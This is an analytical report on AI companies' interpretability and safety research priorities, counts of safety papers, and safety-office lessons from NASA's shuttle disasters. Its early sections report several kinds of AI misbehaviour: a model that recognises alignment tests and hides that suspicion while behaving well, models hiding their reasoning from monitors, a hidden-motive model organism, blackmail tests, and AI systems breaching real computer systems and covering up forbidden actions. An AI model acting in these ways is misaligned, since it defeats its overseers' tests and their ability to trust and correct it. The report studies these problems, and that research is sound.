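*Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, which Anthropic published in March 2025, described interpretability as one of the company's "highest-risk, highest-reward investments". A few months later, interpretability research proved useful for a release.

When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misbehaviour fell to zero. This result was misleading because the model had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action when it did. Jack Lindsey's team found a direction in the model's activations that was stronger when the model recognised a test. When they subtracted that direction while the model ran, misbehaviour rose to about 8 per cent, according to Google DeepMind's account in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

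The true rate could be higher than 8 per cent, because the subtraction only partly suppressed the model's awareness of the test. It could also be lower, if changing the activations disturbed the model in other ways. Even so, the audit showed that a perfect score was unreliable.

By the next year, researchers had a tool that could describe activations in words. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes the tool as two modified copies of the model under study. The first copy receives an activation and writes a description of it. The second receives only that description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training rewards the pair for rebuilding it accurately, so the description has to carry more and more information. When Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a rhyming couplet, for example, the tool's description mentioned "rabbit" before the model reached the end of the line.

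*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team used this tool in the audit before Opus 4.6's release. An early version of the model sometimes answered English questions in other languages, a problem any product manager would want fixed, and the tool helped researchers find the training data responsible.

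In the blackmail test, Claude sometimes behaved well without mentioning that it might be in a test, but the tool's descriptions of its activations included phrases like "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Anthropic then looked elsewhere for similar signs that Claude suspected a test.

| What Claude was doing | How often the tool found signs that it recognised a test |
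|---|---|
| A test of whether it would take destructive actions while coding | 16% of the time, though Claude never said so |
| Problems from SWE-bench Verified, a common coding benchmark | 26% of problems |
| Real conversations with users who had agreed to share them for training | Less than 1% |

The last row is an important check because the tool's descriptions would have meant very little if it had found as much suspicion in ordinary conversations.

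In another experiment, the researchers gave a smaller Claude model a hidden motive that led it to add chocolate to every recipe and ask for tips. Automated auditors with the tool identified the motive in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts, compared with less than 3 per cent for auditors with other interpretability tools.

The tool sometimes invents details, such as words that never appeared in the conversation. Researchers can catch these by rereading the text, but invented thoughts are much harder to catch. Anthropic therefore looks for repeated themes and tries to confirm them with other methods. The tool also takes too much computation to monitor large amounts of text during training.

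The audits applied finished research to a product, but they also gave researchers real examples of a model hiding its suspicions, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to align much stronger systems. Holmstrom and Milgrom's economic model predicts that rewarding release work can increase long-term research when the two kinds of work make each other easier, and this looks like such a case. A researcher improving a general theory of neural networks that month would have had no comparable deadline.

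### What Lindsey's update changed

On 3 December 2026, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the main aim of Anthropic's team had historically been "fully understanding the mechanisms of neural network models". Over the past year, the team had moved towards work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It would concentrate on detecting misalignment that models don't put into words and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. It also kept a programme of basic research on how models think and how training in one situation affects behaviour in others.

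Lindsey's explanation starts with what current safety work needs. Claude and other AI systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and the team had put considerable effort into investigating such incidents. Investigators want to know what information led the model to act as it did, but the model's own account may be incomplete or false.

Written reasoning was also becoming less useful for monitoring. Anthropic had found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI had reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If this trend continues, developers will need monitors that read activations. Researchers who took up interpretability to prepare for advanced AI could reasonably see this as the emergency they had been preparing for.

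A third concern was that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", so efforts to shape Claude's character may change its behaviour only in narrow situations. Kutasov and colleagues had seen this problem in Sonnet 4.5, whose training against blackmail carried over poorly to unfamiliar situations. Interpretability researchers could help by predicting what a model will learn before the company trains it.

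There is no public evidence that a new boss caused the change. In December 2026, Anthropic's *Research* page still listed Interpretability and Alignment as separate teams. Release schedules are a more convincing cause here than at Google DeepMind. Anthropic audits its models before release, and in 2026 it released them in quick succession, so questions kept arising. But many of the incidents happened during tests or after release, and a slower schedule would not have made them less urgent.

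A horizon of 6 to 18 months also makes more sense to people who expect very capable systems soon. In 2025, before interpretability had contributed much to releases, Amodei presented it as a race against the growing power of AI. His belief may explain why Anthropic funded the research in the first place, but the incidents better explain why the team's questions changed when they did.

Three days before Lindsey's update, Amodei announced that Anthropic was pausing the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security work could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The pause can't have caused a shift that had been under way for a year, but it could help explain it. A long pause should give the team more time for basic research if release deadlines were the main pressure. If the main pressure came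 from incidents and hidden reasoning, the team should stay just as busy with them, because Anthropic's staff will keep training and using new models.

### OpenAI after Superalignment

Interpretability work at OpenAI continued after the Superalignment team was disbanded in May 2024. The autoencoder for GPT-4 appeared the following month, so the researchers must have done most of the work before the team closed. Later projects are better evidence of what the merged research division would support.

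In 2025, OpenAI researchers used sparse autoencoders to investigate why training a model to give bad answers on one narrow subject could make it unethical on many others. Jan Betley and colleagues, who worked elsewhere, had discovered this effect. For example, a model trained to give wrong advice about car repairs might later recommend crime to someone who needed money. The OpenAI team compared GPT-4o's internal features before and after such training and found a group that became more active, which they called "misaligned persona" features. One of these could be used to predict whether a model would misbehave in this broader way. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples restored the model's normal behaviour.

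This project's question came from a surprising scientific result, and the researchers wanted to know why the bad behaviour spread. The work also had an obvious practical use, since a company could watch for the feature while training a product. Their interest can be explained without a release deadline or a new manager.

Basic research also continued. In November 2025, Leo Gao and other OpenAI researchers published work on small language models in which they forced most connections to zero. The models were less capable for their size, but the researchers could trace complete computations in them, such as how a model matches a closing quotation mark in a program to the opening one. This was close to the original aim of reading a network like source code, and OpenAI was supporting it 18 months after Superalignment closed.

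Dan Mossing worked on a 2023 OpenAI project that used a language model to write explanations of neurons, and on the 2025 study of misaligned personas. He later co-wrote Anthropic's paper on natural language autoencoders, which also use a model to explain activations in words. He seems to be another researcher who took his subject with him to a new company.

The strongest demand for quick answers came in summer 2026, when OpenAI staff were trying to understand how the company's models had caused security breaches. During that time, Sam Altman and other leaders spoke several times with Goodfire, an interpretability start-up that Anthropic had backed. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that they considered buying it. Goodfire declined, and in November OpenAI instead brought in Goodfire's researchers as one of four groups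 of outside assessors.

Goodfire's main task is "training run monitoring, debugging, and alignment", and its findings are primarily for OpenAI's own researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought this looked a lot like contract work, though he was glad that OpenAI was getting more help. An arrangement like this may produce better models without giving the public an independent judgement of them.

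OpenAI held talks with Goodfire the same summer that Mia Glaese took charge of both research and safety. Her appointment could have encouraged OpenAI to connect interpretability more closely with training, but the breaches are a simpler explanation for Altman's sudden interest. The Information later reported that he was particularly drawn to the work of Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher now at Goodfire. That work is among the most fundamental in interpretability, so Altman wasn't interested only in quick repairs.

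### Better science, or less understanding?

Part of the case for practical tests is scientific honesty. An interpretability researcher can easily find a feature that seems to mean "deception" and never learn that it also responds to card games. A practical task could reveal her mistake. Nanda's team thought it had wasted time in 2024 because its measurements could improve for months without showing whether autoencoders were useful.

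Anthropic's researchers have since tested their own tools this way. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) found unexpected behaviour in language models and made small changes to the prompts to learn what had caused it. They then asked AI agents to predict the results. Agents with tools that read activations did no better than agents that only read the conversation. Three of the four researchers had also worked on natural language autoencoders, so they had reason to hope for a better result. A team that only collected impressive examples would probably not have discovered this.

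Critics worry about research that can't pass such a test yet. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that a tool for reading a model's internals takes more resources than questioning the model, yet has to beat it on the same task. Over time, the projects that survive are those that improved a score, whether or not anyone understands the model better. The essay gives natural language autoencoders as an example, because nobody can trace which part of an activation produced a particular sentence in their descriptions.

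One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected more broadly that important discoveries are "often driven by open-ended curiosity and a drive to uncover deep truths". Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would be used, let alone within ten years. Another commenter replied that most progress comes from modest improvements, and that some people do expect such improvements to reduce the danger from AI substantially. They disagree partly about AI itself, because if aligning a very powerful system requires a deep theory of intelligence, many useful repairs to current models may not produce one.

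Practical tests can also stop measuring what they were meant to measure. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a largely sympathetic review, points out that Nanda's team did not explain how researchers would notice this. It happened in the Sonnet 4.5 audit, where the model reached a perfect score on Anthropic's misbehaviour tests, a practical measure of alignment, because it had learned to recognise them. Researchers became suspicious when the rate of misbehaviour fell to zero, but they might have mistaken a fall to 3 per cent for progress.

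Researchers may also have lost hope in the ambitious aim too early. In October 2026, Cammarata argued that the famous examples of tangled neurons had misled the field, including himself. His own project at OpenAI in 2023 had found fewer than 2 per cent of neurons understandable. Using better tools on a modern model, Qwen3-32B, he now estimates that about 90 per cent have one main function, if each neuron's positive and negative responses are counted separately. Many responses that seemed unrelated had grown out of the main one. For example, a neuron that first detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". If he is right, sparse autoencoders were built to solve a problem that mostly did not exist.

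Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and testingthewaters notes that nobody outside the large companies knows whether it holds for their private models. The first practical results are mixed. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that single neurons could steer a model's behaviour about as well as tools that need special training. The neurons also helped auditors find hidden behaviour, but the neurons were usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples at detecting harmful text. A team that judged them only as filters might therefore have dropped them.

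Nanda's team recommended that more researchers take the practical approach "on the margin", which assumes that enough others will continue the ambitious work. That assumption is weaker now that Anthropic's team has moved in the same direction. Goodfire is pursuing the older, more ambitious aim, but it is a start-up that needs customers, and OpenAI has just asked it to monitor training runs.

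## Does published research show an effect of placement?

Interpretability researchers at Anthropic and Google DeepMind took up more practical questions, although neither company is known to have given them new managers. To find out whether teams that did move to new managers changed their work more than these researchers did, we would need a record of what each team worked on. The nearest public substitute is the papers that companies publish, which several people have counted. None of the counts shows an effect of placement, mainly because nobody designed them to test for one, but they rule out some simple theories about which topics companies prefer to study.

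### Eighty papers from three companies

In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) collected papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They included a paper if it could help developers build AI that is unlikely to cause large-scale harm through misuse or accidents, and if it either appeared on a company's website or had a first author who worked there. They put each paper in the one category that fitted it best. The table uses the corrected version of the study from September 2024, which has 80 papers. The first version had 61 because faulty code had missed some.

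| Approach | Papers | Share | What the study expected companies to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | 31 | 39% | Keep it up |
| Interpretability | 19 | 24% | Keep it up |
| Robustness (behaving well on unusual or hostile inputs) | 10 | 13% | Keep it up |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | 11% | Keep it up |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 | 4% | Do somewhat more |
| Honest AI | 3 | 4% | Do somewhat more |
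| Safety by design (safer alternatives to today's neural networks) | 2 | 3% | Neglect it |
| Unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge) | 2 | 3% | Do somewhat more |
| Model organisms (models deliberately built to misbehave, for study) | 1 | 1% | Neglect it |
| Multi-agent safety (risks when AI systems interact) | 0 | 0% | Neglect it |
| Control (limiting the harm a misaligned model can do) | 0 | 0% | Do somewhat more |

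These categories don't separate near-term mitigation from long-term research. The largest one includes the human feedback that made ChatGPT pleasant to use, but Delaney and colleagues also include OpenAI's experiments in using weaker models to train stronger ones. The 39 per cent could be mostly product work or mostly preparation for superhuman systems.

The companies differ most clearly in interpretability. Delaney and colleagues attribute 12 of 17 interpretability papers to Anthropic, although their corrected total for the category is 19, so the 17 may be left over from the study's first version. In a comment on Stein-Perlman's *IAPS* (2024), a forum post about the study, Arthur Conmy of Google DeepMind objected that the study had missed about half of his company's interpretability work. He listed three papers, two blog posts and two more papers that would count under a broad definition.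 Adding all seven would cut Anthropic's share from 71 to 50 per cent.

Delaney replied that the missing papers had no suitable keyword in their titles and weren't linked from the company's website. The study had included Anthropic's informal *Circuits Updates* because Anthropic calls them papers on its website. Some of the apparent difference in research interests therefore came from how two companies label their web pages.

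### Which areas would companies neglect?

Because companies keep some research private, Delaney and colleagues also considered how each approach would benefit a company's reputation, its dealings with regulators and the usefulness of its products. Human feedback helps with all three by making a chatbot less offensive, less likely to give illegal advice and much more helpful. Among human feedback methods, they expected companies to prefer those that bring benefits quickly to slower ones such as debate.

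They expected companies to neglect three areas. Model organisms don't improve a product, and they might alarm the public, encourage regulation or help someone prove in court that the company knew about a danger. It may be unclear who is at fault when several companies' AI systems interact and something goes wrong, so no company has a strong reason to study the problem. Safety by design could take many years and lead to less capable systems.

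The forecast about model organisms has been the least accurate. By mid-2026, the Future of Life Institute had found staff from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind mentoring outside researchers on the subject. Anthropic's model with a hidden preference for chocolate is a model organism, and so are the badly trained models in which OpenAI found "misaligned persona" features. Regulation may have encouraged related work. Anthropic's researchers ran the blackmail tests partly to have something to show policymakers, whereas the incentives analysis had assumed that companies would avoid producing such evidence. Delaney and colleagues allowed for an exception at Anthropic, whose researchers had pioneered model organisms. That exception doesn't explain OpenAI's work, which seems to have followed up a surprising discovery by outsiders.

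The other two forecasts seem to have held up better. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) classified papers from ten AI conferences between 2020 and 2025 and found 2,182 about safety, from companies and everyone else. Only 19 were mainly about multi-agent safety, and 37 were about agent foundations, a theoretical subject that Delaney and colleagues treat as part of safety by design. OpenAI's small language models with most connections removed come close to safety by design, but they are still neural networks. Google DeepMind had done relevant multi-agent work before 2024, including Melting Pot, a set of cooperation tests that the 80-paper study's search rules excluded.

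Work on control has grown, as Delaney and colleagues expected, but often outside the conferences. Silva found only two conference papers mainly about it. The Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI now has a system that reads the full conversations and written reasoning of its internal coding agents and warns staff when an agent may be acting against a user's wishes or breaking security rules. A team could spend a year building such a system and publish only a blog post about it.

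The incentives analysis can't explain why two safety teams in the same company choose different problems, because all of a company's safety teams share its reputation, legal risks and products. These shared incentives can explain a shift across the whole company, and if one team has recently moved, it would be easy to mistakenly attribute the shift to the move.

### Less research on products in use

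In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) made a wider count, starting with 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written at five companies (the same three plus Meta and Microsoft) or six American universities. They then used keywords, followed by a language model, to pick out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability. If a paper had authors from several institutions, they divided credit in proportion to the number of authors from each.

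Company research increasingly focused on alignment and testing, mostly before a model's release. Attention to bias had fallen, and universities now did most of the work on it. Strauss and colleagues also searched for papers on risky uses, such as medicine and finance, and on problems such as misinformation, persuasion and copyright. Such papers made up 4 per cent of the companies' generative AI papers and 6 per cent of the universities'.

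This is evidence against the view that commercial pressure always pushes researchers towards present-day harms. If it did, we would expect companies to publish a lot about misinformation and bias, which affect people now, and little about alignment.

Commercial pressure may favour research on some present-day harms over others. Universities published 53 papers on misinformation and companies published 8. On accuracy, which covers invented facts and coding errors, universities published 28 and companies 24, even though universities published more than twice as many generative AI papers overall. Companies have a commercial reason to study accuracy, because a chatbot that invents facts is a worse product. Research showing that people become addicted to a chatbot is more likely to be used in a lawsuit, and Strauss and colleagues found no company papers on addiction. Legal risk can make a company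 fix a problem, as it did with Meta's housing adverts, but it can also discourage the company from publishing research on later problems.

Research done before release need not be long-term. In the classification that Strauss and colleagues used, alignment includes making models functional and helpful. An engineer who tests for jailbreaks the week before a launch is working before deployment, but her work is near-term mitigation. A company that puts all its safety staff into launch preparation would therefore appear in this count to focus on alignment and testing.

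Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives and a belief in existential risk, which treats the model itself as the main danger. That belief could well matter, since people who joined a company to prevent a catastrophe would probably want to study alignment under any manager. But universities, which have no chatbots to sell, gave these risky uses only slightly more attention. They may lack the data, because companies rarely share records of how people use their products. The neglect also extends well beyond the companies. Fewer than 1 per cent of the safety papers in Silva's conference sample used evidence from deployed systems.

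The decline in research on bias is harder to explain as a change in fashion. Silva found that AI ethics, which includes bias, kept a steady 5 to 7 per cent of conference papers from 2020 to 2025, so the wider field had not lost interest. Microsoft and Meta both broke up responsible AI teams in 2023, within the period that Strauss and colleagues studied. This overlap is the strongest hint in any of the counts that organisation affects research, but it concerns the effect of closing a team, and the claim that closing a team reduces work on its subject is weaker than the claim that moving one does. Legal caution could also have caused the decline. The figures for Meta are probably too low as well, because Strauss and colleagues did not collect papers from its website by hand.

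### Newer counts disagree

The Future of Life Institute examined nine companies and counted the papers they had published up to May 2026 that could plausibly help prevent large-scale harm from misuse or misalignment. Five of the nine published at least one such paper in 2025.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January to May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 |
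| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 |
| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

OpenAI dissolved Superalignment in May 2024 and published six times as many of these papers that year as the year before. Some must have come from work the team had nearly finished. But OpenAI still published nine in 2025, so output didn't collapse. These counts can't show whether the later papers addressed different questions, as several of OpenAI's projects did once researchers were working on production models.

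The number of papers from Google DeepMind fell while its long-term safety team stayed inside the laboratory and grew by more than a third in 2023 and again in 2024. The team may have published less, or published in forms that the count leaves out. For the earlier years, the institute relied on Zach Stein-Perlman's *List of AI safety papers from companies, 2023–2024*, which mostly ignores collaborations and so would exclude much of the research that Google DeepMind's staff supervised outside the company. Stein-Perlman also gave up on having experts score the papers for quality, and thought that such scores would mostly show where good researchers want to work.

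The rise in 2024 also extended beyond OpenAI and Anthropic. Safety's share of the conference papers that Silva classified rose from 1.5 per cent in 2023 to 4 per cent in 2024. Almost any company would therefore have seemed to be turning towards safety that year, however it organised its teams.

Another count appears to contradict the institute's. Finke's *How much of AI labs research is safety* used a language model to classify 59 posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind by title. Safety's share was rising at OpenAI and falling at Anthropic, though the margins of error overlapped or nearly did. Anthropic's share could have fallen even if it published more safety research, provided its other research grew faster. A reader also pointed out that many of Anthropic's safety posts appear only on a separate alignment blog, which Finke's program had not searched, so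 the apparent decline may reflect where Anthropic put its posts.

Companies' public writing is no better a guide. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), a study of OpenAI's language over a decade, found that the frequency of the words "safety" and "risk" in the company's web articles peaked in 2024. OpenAI closed its Superalignment and AGI Readiness teams that year.

### What a list of papers leaves out

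Some kinds of safety research are more likely to be published than others. As Delaney and colleagues point out, a paper on defending models against attacks can help the attackers, whereas interpretability is fairly safe to publish. Suppose the safety team at Halden AI has ten long-term projects and ten near-term ones, and publishes eight of the first kind and two of the second, so 80 per cent of its papers are long-term. The team then moves under product, and a year later it has five long-term projects and 15 near-term ones. If it publishes at the same rates, it produces four long-term papers and three near-term ones. An outsider would conclude that the team still does mostly long-term research, when three-quarters of its projects are now near-term.

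Publication rules can also change when a company's business does. Strauss and colleagues found that the number of generative AI papers from Google DeepMind fell steeply between 2023 and 2024. They thought the company might be withholding research from competitors, and they linked the drop to its shift from pure research to developing Gemini.

The numbers are also very small. The institute counted 12 OpenAI papers for 2024. If a reorganisation had halved the rate at which OpenAI's researchers produced papers, about six would have appeared the next year. Assuming papers arrive at random times, the difference between totals of 12 and six has a standard deviation of √(12 + 6), or about 4.2. Chance could easily produce a fall of six, which is less than one and a half standard deviations. A single year's count could therefore miss even a halving of output, and the actual fall from 12 to 9 is almost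 no evidence of a change.

### What else could change a team's work

A complete list of a team's projects, published or not, would fix most of these problems. It would show whether the team's work had changed, but not why. The table lists possible explanations other than placement, and each leaves evidence that a researcher could look for.

| Explanation | A case where it may have mattered | What would point to it instead of placement |
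|---|---|---|
| Stronger models | OpenAI's first reasoning models let researchers read something close to a model's plans | Teams that never moved change direction when they get similar models |
| Incidents | OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 | The change begins with the incident, also affects teams that stayed put, and fades as the emergency passes |
| Departures | About half of OpenAI's AGI safety staff had left by August 2024 | People who stay keep their old subjects |
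| Executives' priorities | Mark Zuckerberg's interest in bias set the agenda of Facebook's Responsible AI team | The work changes when the executive's mind does, even if the team reports to the same people |
| Scientific results | Sparse autoencoders disappointed Google DeepMind's researchers | Researchers elsewhere, including at universities, also lose interest in the method |
| Publication rules | Google DeepMind published fewer papers after 2023 | Internal project lists stay the same while the public list shrinks |

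Executives' priorities are the hardest of these to separate from placement, because they can cause both the move and the change in work. A chief executive who wants quick fixes may put the safety team under product to get them. If the team then does more near-term work, the new reporting line may have caused the change, or she might have got the same result by asking the team's old manager. To tell which, we would need cases in which an executive wanted the same thing from two teams and moved only one.

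Several explanations can also be true at once. An incident can lead an executive to reorganise, and the reorganisation can lead researchers to leave. At OpenAI, all three happened within a few weeks in the summer of 2026, so even very good records from those weeks might not separate the explanations.

### A better test

The most useful comparison would be between two safety teams in one company, only one of which moves. Both would have the same models, incidents and senior executives, so any effect of these on the teams' work should appear in both. Suppose each team spent 60 per cent of its time on long-term research before the move. Two years later, the team that moved spends 35 per cent and the team that stayed spends 50 per cent. The first team's share has fallen by 25 percentage points and the second's by 10. The second team's fall is an estimate of what would have happened without the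 move, so the estimated effect of the move is the difference, a fall of 15 points. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It assumes that the two teams would otherwise have changed at the same pace, so the researcher should check that they did in the years before the move.

Testing for an effect of placement would require records from inside the company. They should include projects that the team abandoned or never published, and the date each project started, because a paper that appears six months after a team moves was probably begun before the move. Staff time and computing power would measure the team's priorities better than the number of projects, since a filter built in two days and a study that took two years each count as one project. People who don't know which team moved, or when, should judge whether each project is near-term, long-term or both.

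The study should also follow individual staff, including those who leave, to separate changes in what the remaining staff do from changes caused by hiring and departures. The move may itself cause some people to join or leave.

Google's transfer of its 90-person responsibility team to global affairs comes closest to this design. Other safety teams stayed in Google DeepMind, under the same new head and with access to the same Gemini models. Google also refused some members' requests to transfer to research teams that were staying. This was hard on them but would help the study, because it kept the people most interested in research from moving into the comparison group, although they could still resign.

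The comparison would have flaws. The team that moved tests models for dangerous abilities and studies users, while the main long-term team works on alignment, so a new release could affect the two quite differently. The teams that stayed may also have to take over some of the testing, which would make their own work more near-term and make the effect of the move look smaller than it was. And although the transfer involves 90 people, it is one decision by one company, so it provides only one test of what a new boss does. A convincing answer would need a dozen or more such moves at several companies, preferably including some that happened for reasons unrelated to research, such as an executive's retirement.

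No company has published records like these. Collecting them would not be very difficult, because companies already track who uses their computing clusters and for what. A company could protect confidential details by letting outsiders read the project list and publish only the percentages. Eleven weeks, the length of METR's 2026 visit to Anthropic, would probably be enough to establish what a company's safety researchers had worked on over the previous two years.

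## What have other industries learned about independent safety units?

After disasters in spaceflight, banking and aviation, investigators and economists examined who had managed the people responsible for spotting danger. These industries therefore offer more evidence about reporting lines than AI companies do. Independence could help such people stop a dangerous decision or study a risk that their colleagues have neglected. Most of the evidence is about stopping dangerous decisions.

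### Challenger and the silent safety staff

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of the booster rockets, and hot gas escaped through it. The evening before, staff at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center had discussed the launch by teleconference with Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters. Nobody thought to invite a safety representative. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986), often called the Rogers Commission, heard many hours of testimony before it realised that no witness had mentioned NASA's safety staff.

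Most of these staff worked for the people they were supposed to check. At Marshall, the director of reliability and quality assurance reported to the director of science and engineering, who oversaw the development of shuttle hardware. At Kennedy Space Center, most safety groups reported to the supervisors who prepared the shuttle for flight. The chief engineer at headquarters was responsible for safety throughout NASA, but only two of his 20 staff worked on the shuttle's reliability and quality, one for 25 per cent of the time and the other for 10 per cent.

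The commission also found that safety staff had failed to study the most important evidence. In the shuttle's first nine flights, engineers found one problem with the O-rings in this type of joint. From the tenth flight to the twenty-fifth, Challenger's last, more than half the missions had one, but nobody analysed the trend. Wiley Bunn, who ran reliability and quality assurance at Marshall, said his staff had the data and that it "just jumps off the page at you" when properly assembled.

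This failure may have had causes other than dependence on the shuttle's managers. Marshall's safety workforce had been shrinking while the number of flights grew. In 1983, NASA also stopped requiring its centres to report many problems and trends to the shuttle programme's managers in Houston. The director of safety there had requested this change, and later said he had wanted to streamline the system. Even an independent panel of safety advisers, which Congress had set up after a fire killed three astronauts in 1967, missed the danger. The panel looked at the shuttle's tyres, landing gear and booster nozzles, among many other things, but apparently never at the details of the booster joint.

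### How a known risk stayed hidden

The sociologist Diane Vaughan's explanation in *System Effects* doesn't depend on secrecy, since people throughout NASA knew that the O-rings were eroding. The engineers closest to the problem had seen shuttles return safely with damaged rings, so they gradually came to treat the damage as normal. They passed this judgement up to the flight readiness review, a series of four meetings at which anyone could challenge the case for launching. But the people at the higher meetings relied on the engineers' data and analysis, so they confirmed the judgement instead of testing it.

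Vaughan calls this "structural secrecy": the way an organisation divides up its work hides how serious a problem is from the people who oversee it. NASA's safety staff usually heard about a problem only if engineers had already classed it as serious, and they could not run their own tests. Because managers and engineers had followed the procedures, they were convinced that they had done everything possible. In her earlier book on the launch, Vaughan concluded that the accident resulted from mistake rather than misconduct.

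However, after an especially bad case of erosion in 1985, Marshall placed a formal restriction on the next six launches, and the Rogers Commission found that Marshall did not tell the programme's senior managers, although the rules required it to. But Vaughan's account explains why so many people who did know about the erosion still thought it was safe to fly, which rule-breaking can't explain.

It also suggests that a veto alone would have achieved little. If a safety officer had joined the teleconference with the power to stop the launch, he would still have depended on Marshall and Thiokol for the facts. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, he would have had formal authority without real authority. To form his own view, he would have needed staff who could assemble the flight history and test the joint.

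### Columbia and the problem of buying safety

The Rogers Commission recommended a central safety office independent of NASA's programmes, with direct authority over safety work across the agency. NASA created the office within months, under an associate administrator who reported to the head of the agency. The office soon began studying problems in flight, overtime, shortages of spare parts, and landing and crew safety. This is some of the best evidence from NASA that a more independent unit may choose a wider range of subjects, though any safety office would probably have been busy just after a disaster.

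The office did not get direct authority over safety staff at NASA's centres, and most of the staff's funding still came from the activities they oversaw. Government auditors criticised this arrangement in 1990. It was still in place on 1 February 2003, when the shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth and another seven astronauts died. During the launch, a piece of insulating foam had fallen off the fuel tank and damaged the left wing.

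The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes how shuttle managers "bought" safety services from NASA's centres. A programme's budget affected how much checking it received, and the safety experts' jobs depended on the programme they were checking. One official at Johnson Space Center represented the centre, the shuttle programme and NASA headquarters in safety decisions. He also ran a review before each launch in which he was expected to independently assess his own activities.

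Safety staff belonged to the groups that discussed the foam strike while Columbia was in orbit, but they said very little. The accident investigation board thought their position made it hard to do more, because they could either approve the engineers' analysis without checking it or argue in a meeting where "the other side almost always has more information and analytic capability".

A team of engineers asked for pictures of the wing, but managers refused. The engineers then had to prove that the shuttle was in danger without the evidence the pictures might have provided. They relied on a computer model called Crater, although the foam was about 400 times larger than the objects the model was designed for. The board believed that in a stronger safety culture, safety experts would have had the authority to find out beforehand how much impact the wing's panels could withstand. The board tested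 this itself after the accident by firing foam at a panel, which knocked a large hole in it.

No office was responsible for studying the risks to the whole shuttle, either. Since 2001, NASA had required its contractor Boeing to analyse hazards only within separate parts of the vehicle. An analyst studying the fuel tank could therefore treat lost foam as a minor fault in the tank, while one studying the wing might not consider foam at all. NASA listed 4,222 components whose failure could destroy the shuttle and kill its crew, and had granted exceptions to its safety requirements for 3,233 of them. It had left more than a third of those exceptions unreviewed for ten years.

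### What the board wanted

The board recommended an independent engineering authority, paid for directly by headquarters and with no responsibility for schedules or costs. The authority would set technical requirements, have sole power to grant exceptions to them and verify that each shuttle was ready to launch. These powers would help it stop dangerous decisions. It would also analyse trends, examine hazards across the whole shuttle and decide which events counted as abnormal, which would help it choose what to study.

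The board admired the US Navy's nuclear reactor programme, where engineers independent of programme managers owned the technical requirements and were themselves responsible for safety. The Navy had operated reactors for a combined total of more than 5,500 years without a reactor accident. This approach was different from putting safety staff in a separate building to write critical reports. The board complained that NASA's safety engineers were already too far from mainstream engineering to have much effect on the shuttle's design.

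The board's other main example was the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit that checks US Air Force rockets from the design stage until after the flight and has its own laboratory. About 2.9 per cent of the launches it checked failed, compared with 14.6 per cent of commercial launches. Independent checks may not explain the whole difference, because the Air Force and commercial companies may have used different rockets, carried different cargo and spent different amounts on preparation. The board also chose its examples because they had good safety records, so it would have missed any organisation with an equally independent safety unit but a poor record.

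### What NASA did

In late 2004, NASA gave its chief engineer a role, independent of the shuttle programme's managers and budget, in approving shuttle launches (Government Executive, *Risky Business*, 2005). He delegated authority over particular systems and subjects to named experts, and NASA paid for this work from a common fund. In 2006, a new administrator moved the authority into the engineering departments of NASA's centres. This put the engineers involved closer to daily project work, but they could still take disputes with a project manager up a separate chain of command to the administrator.

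NASA also opened an engineering and safety centre whose staff could re-examine recurring problems that project engineers had dismissed as harmless. The agency began designing it before the board published its report, then learned that the board wanted a different body, one with the power to rule on requirements, so it ended up with both. Vaughan thought the centre was a sensible response to warning signs that people had learned to ignore, but wondered whether it would have enough influence to overturn judgements that engineers had held for years.

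NASA has kept its separate chain of authority. Its *Office of Chief Engineer* describes three branches, for engineering, safety, and health, which approve exceptions to the requirements in their own fields. The programme manager remains responsible for flying safely. In 2017, NASA began reviewing whether these arrangements still did what the Columbia board had intended, according to its *BSA Technical Authority Deep Dive* (2018). NASA's *Technical Authority BSA Implementation Plan* (2018) records that a council of senior officials then decided to leave the structure as it was.

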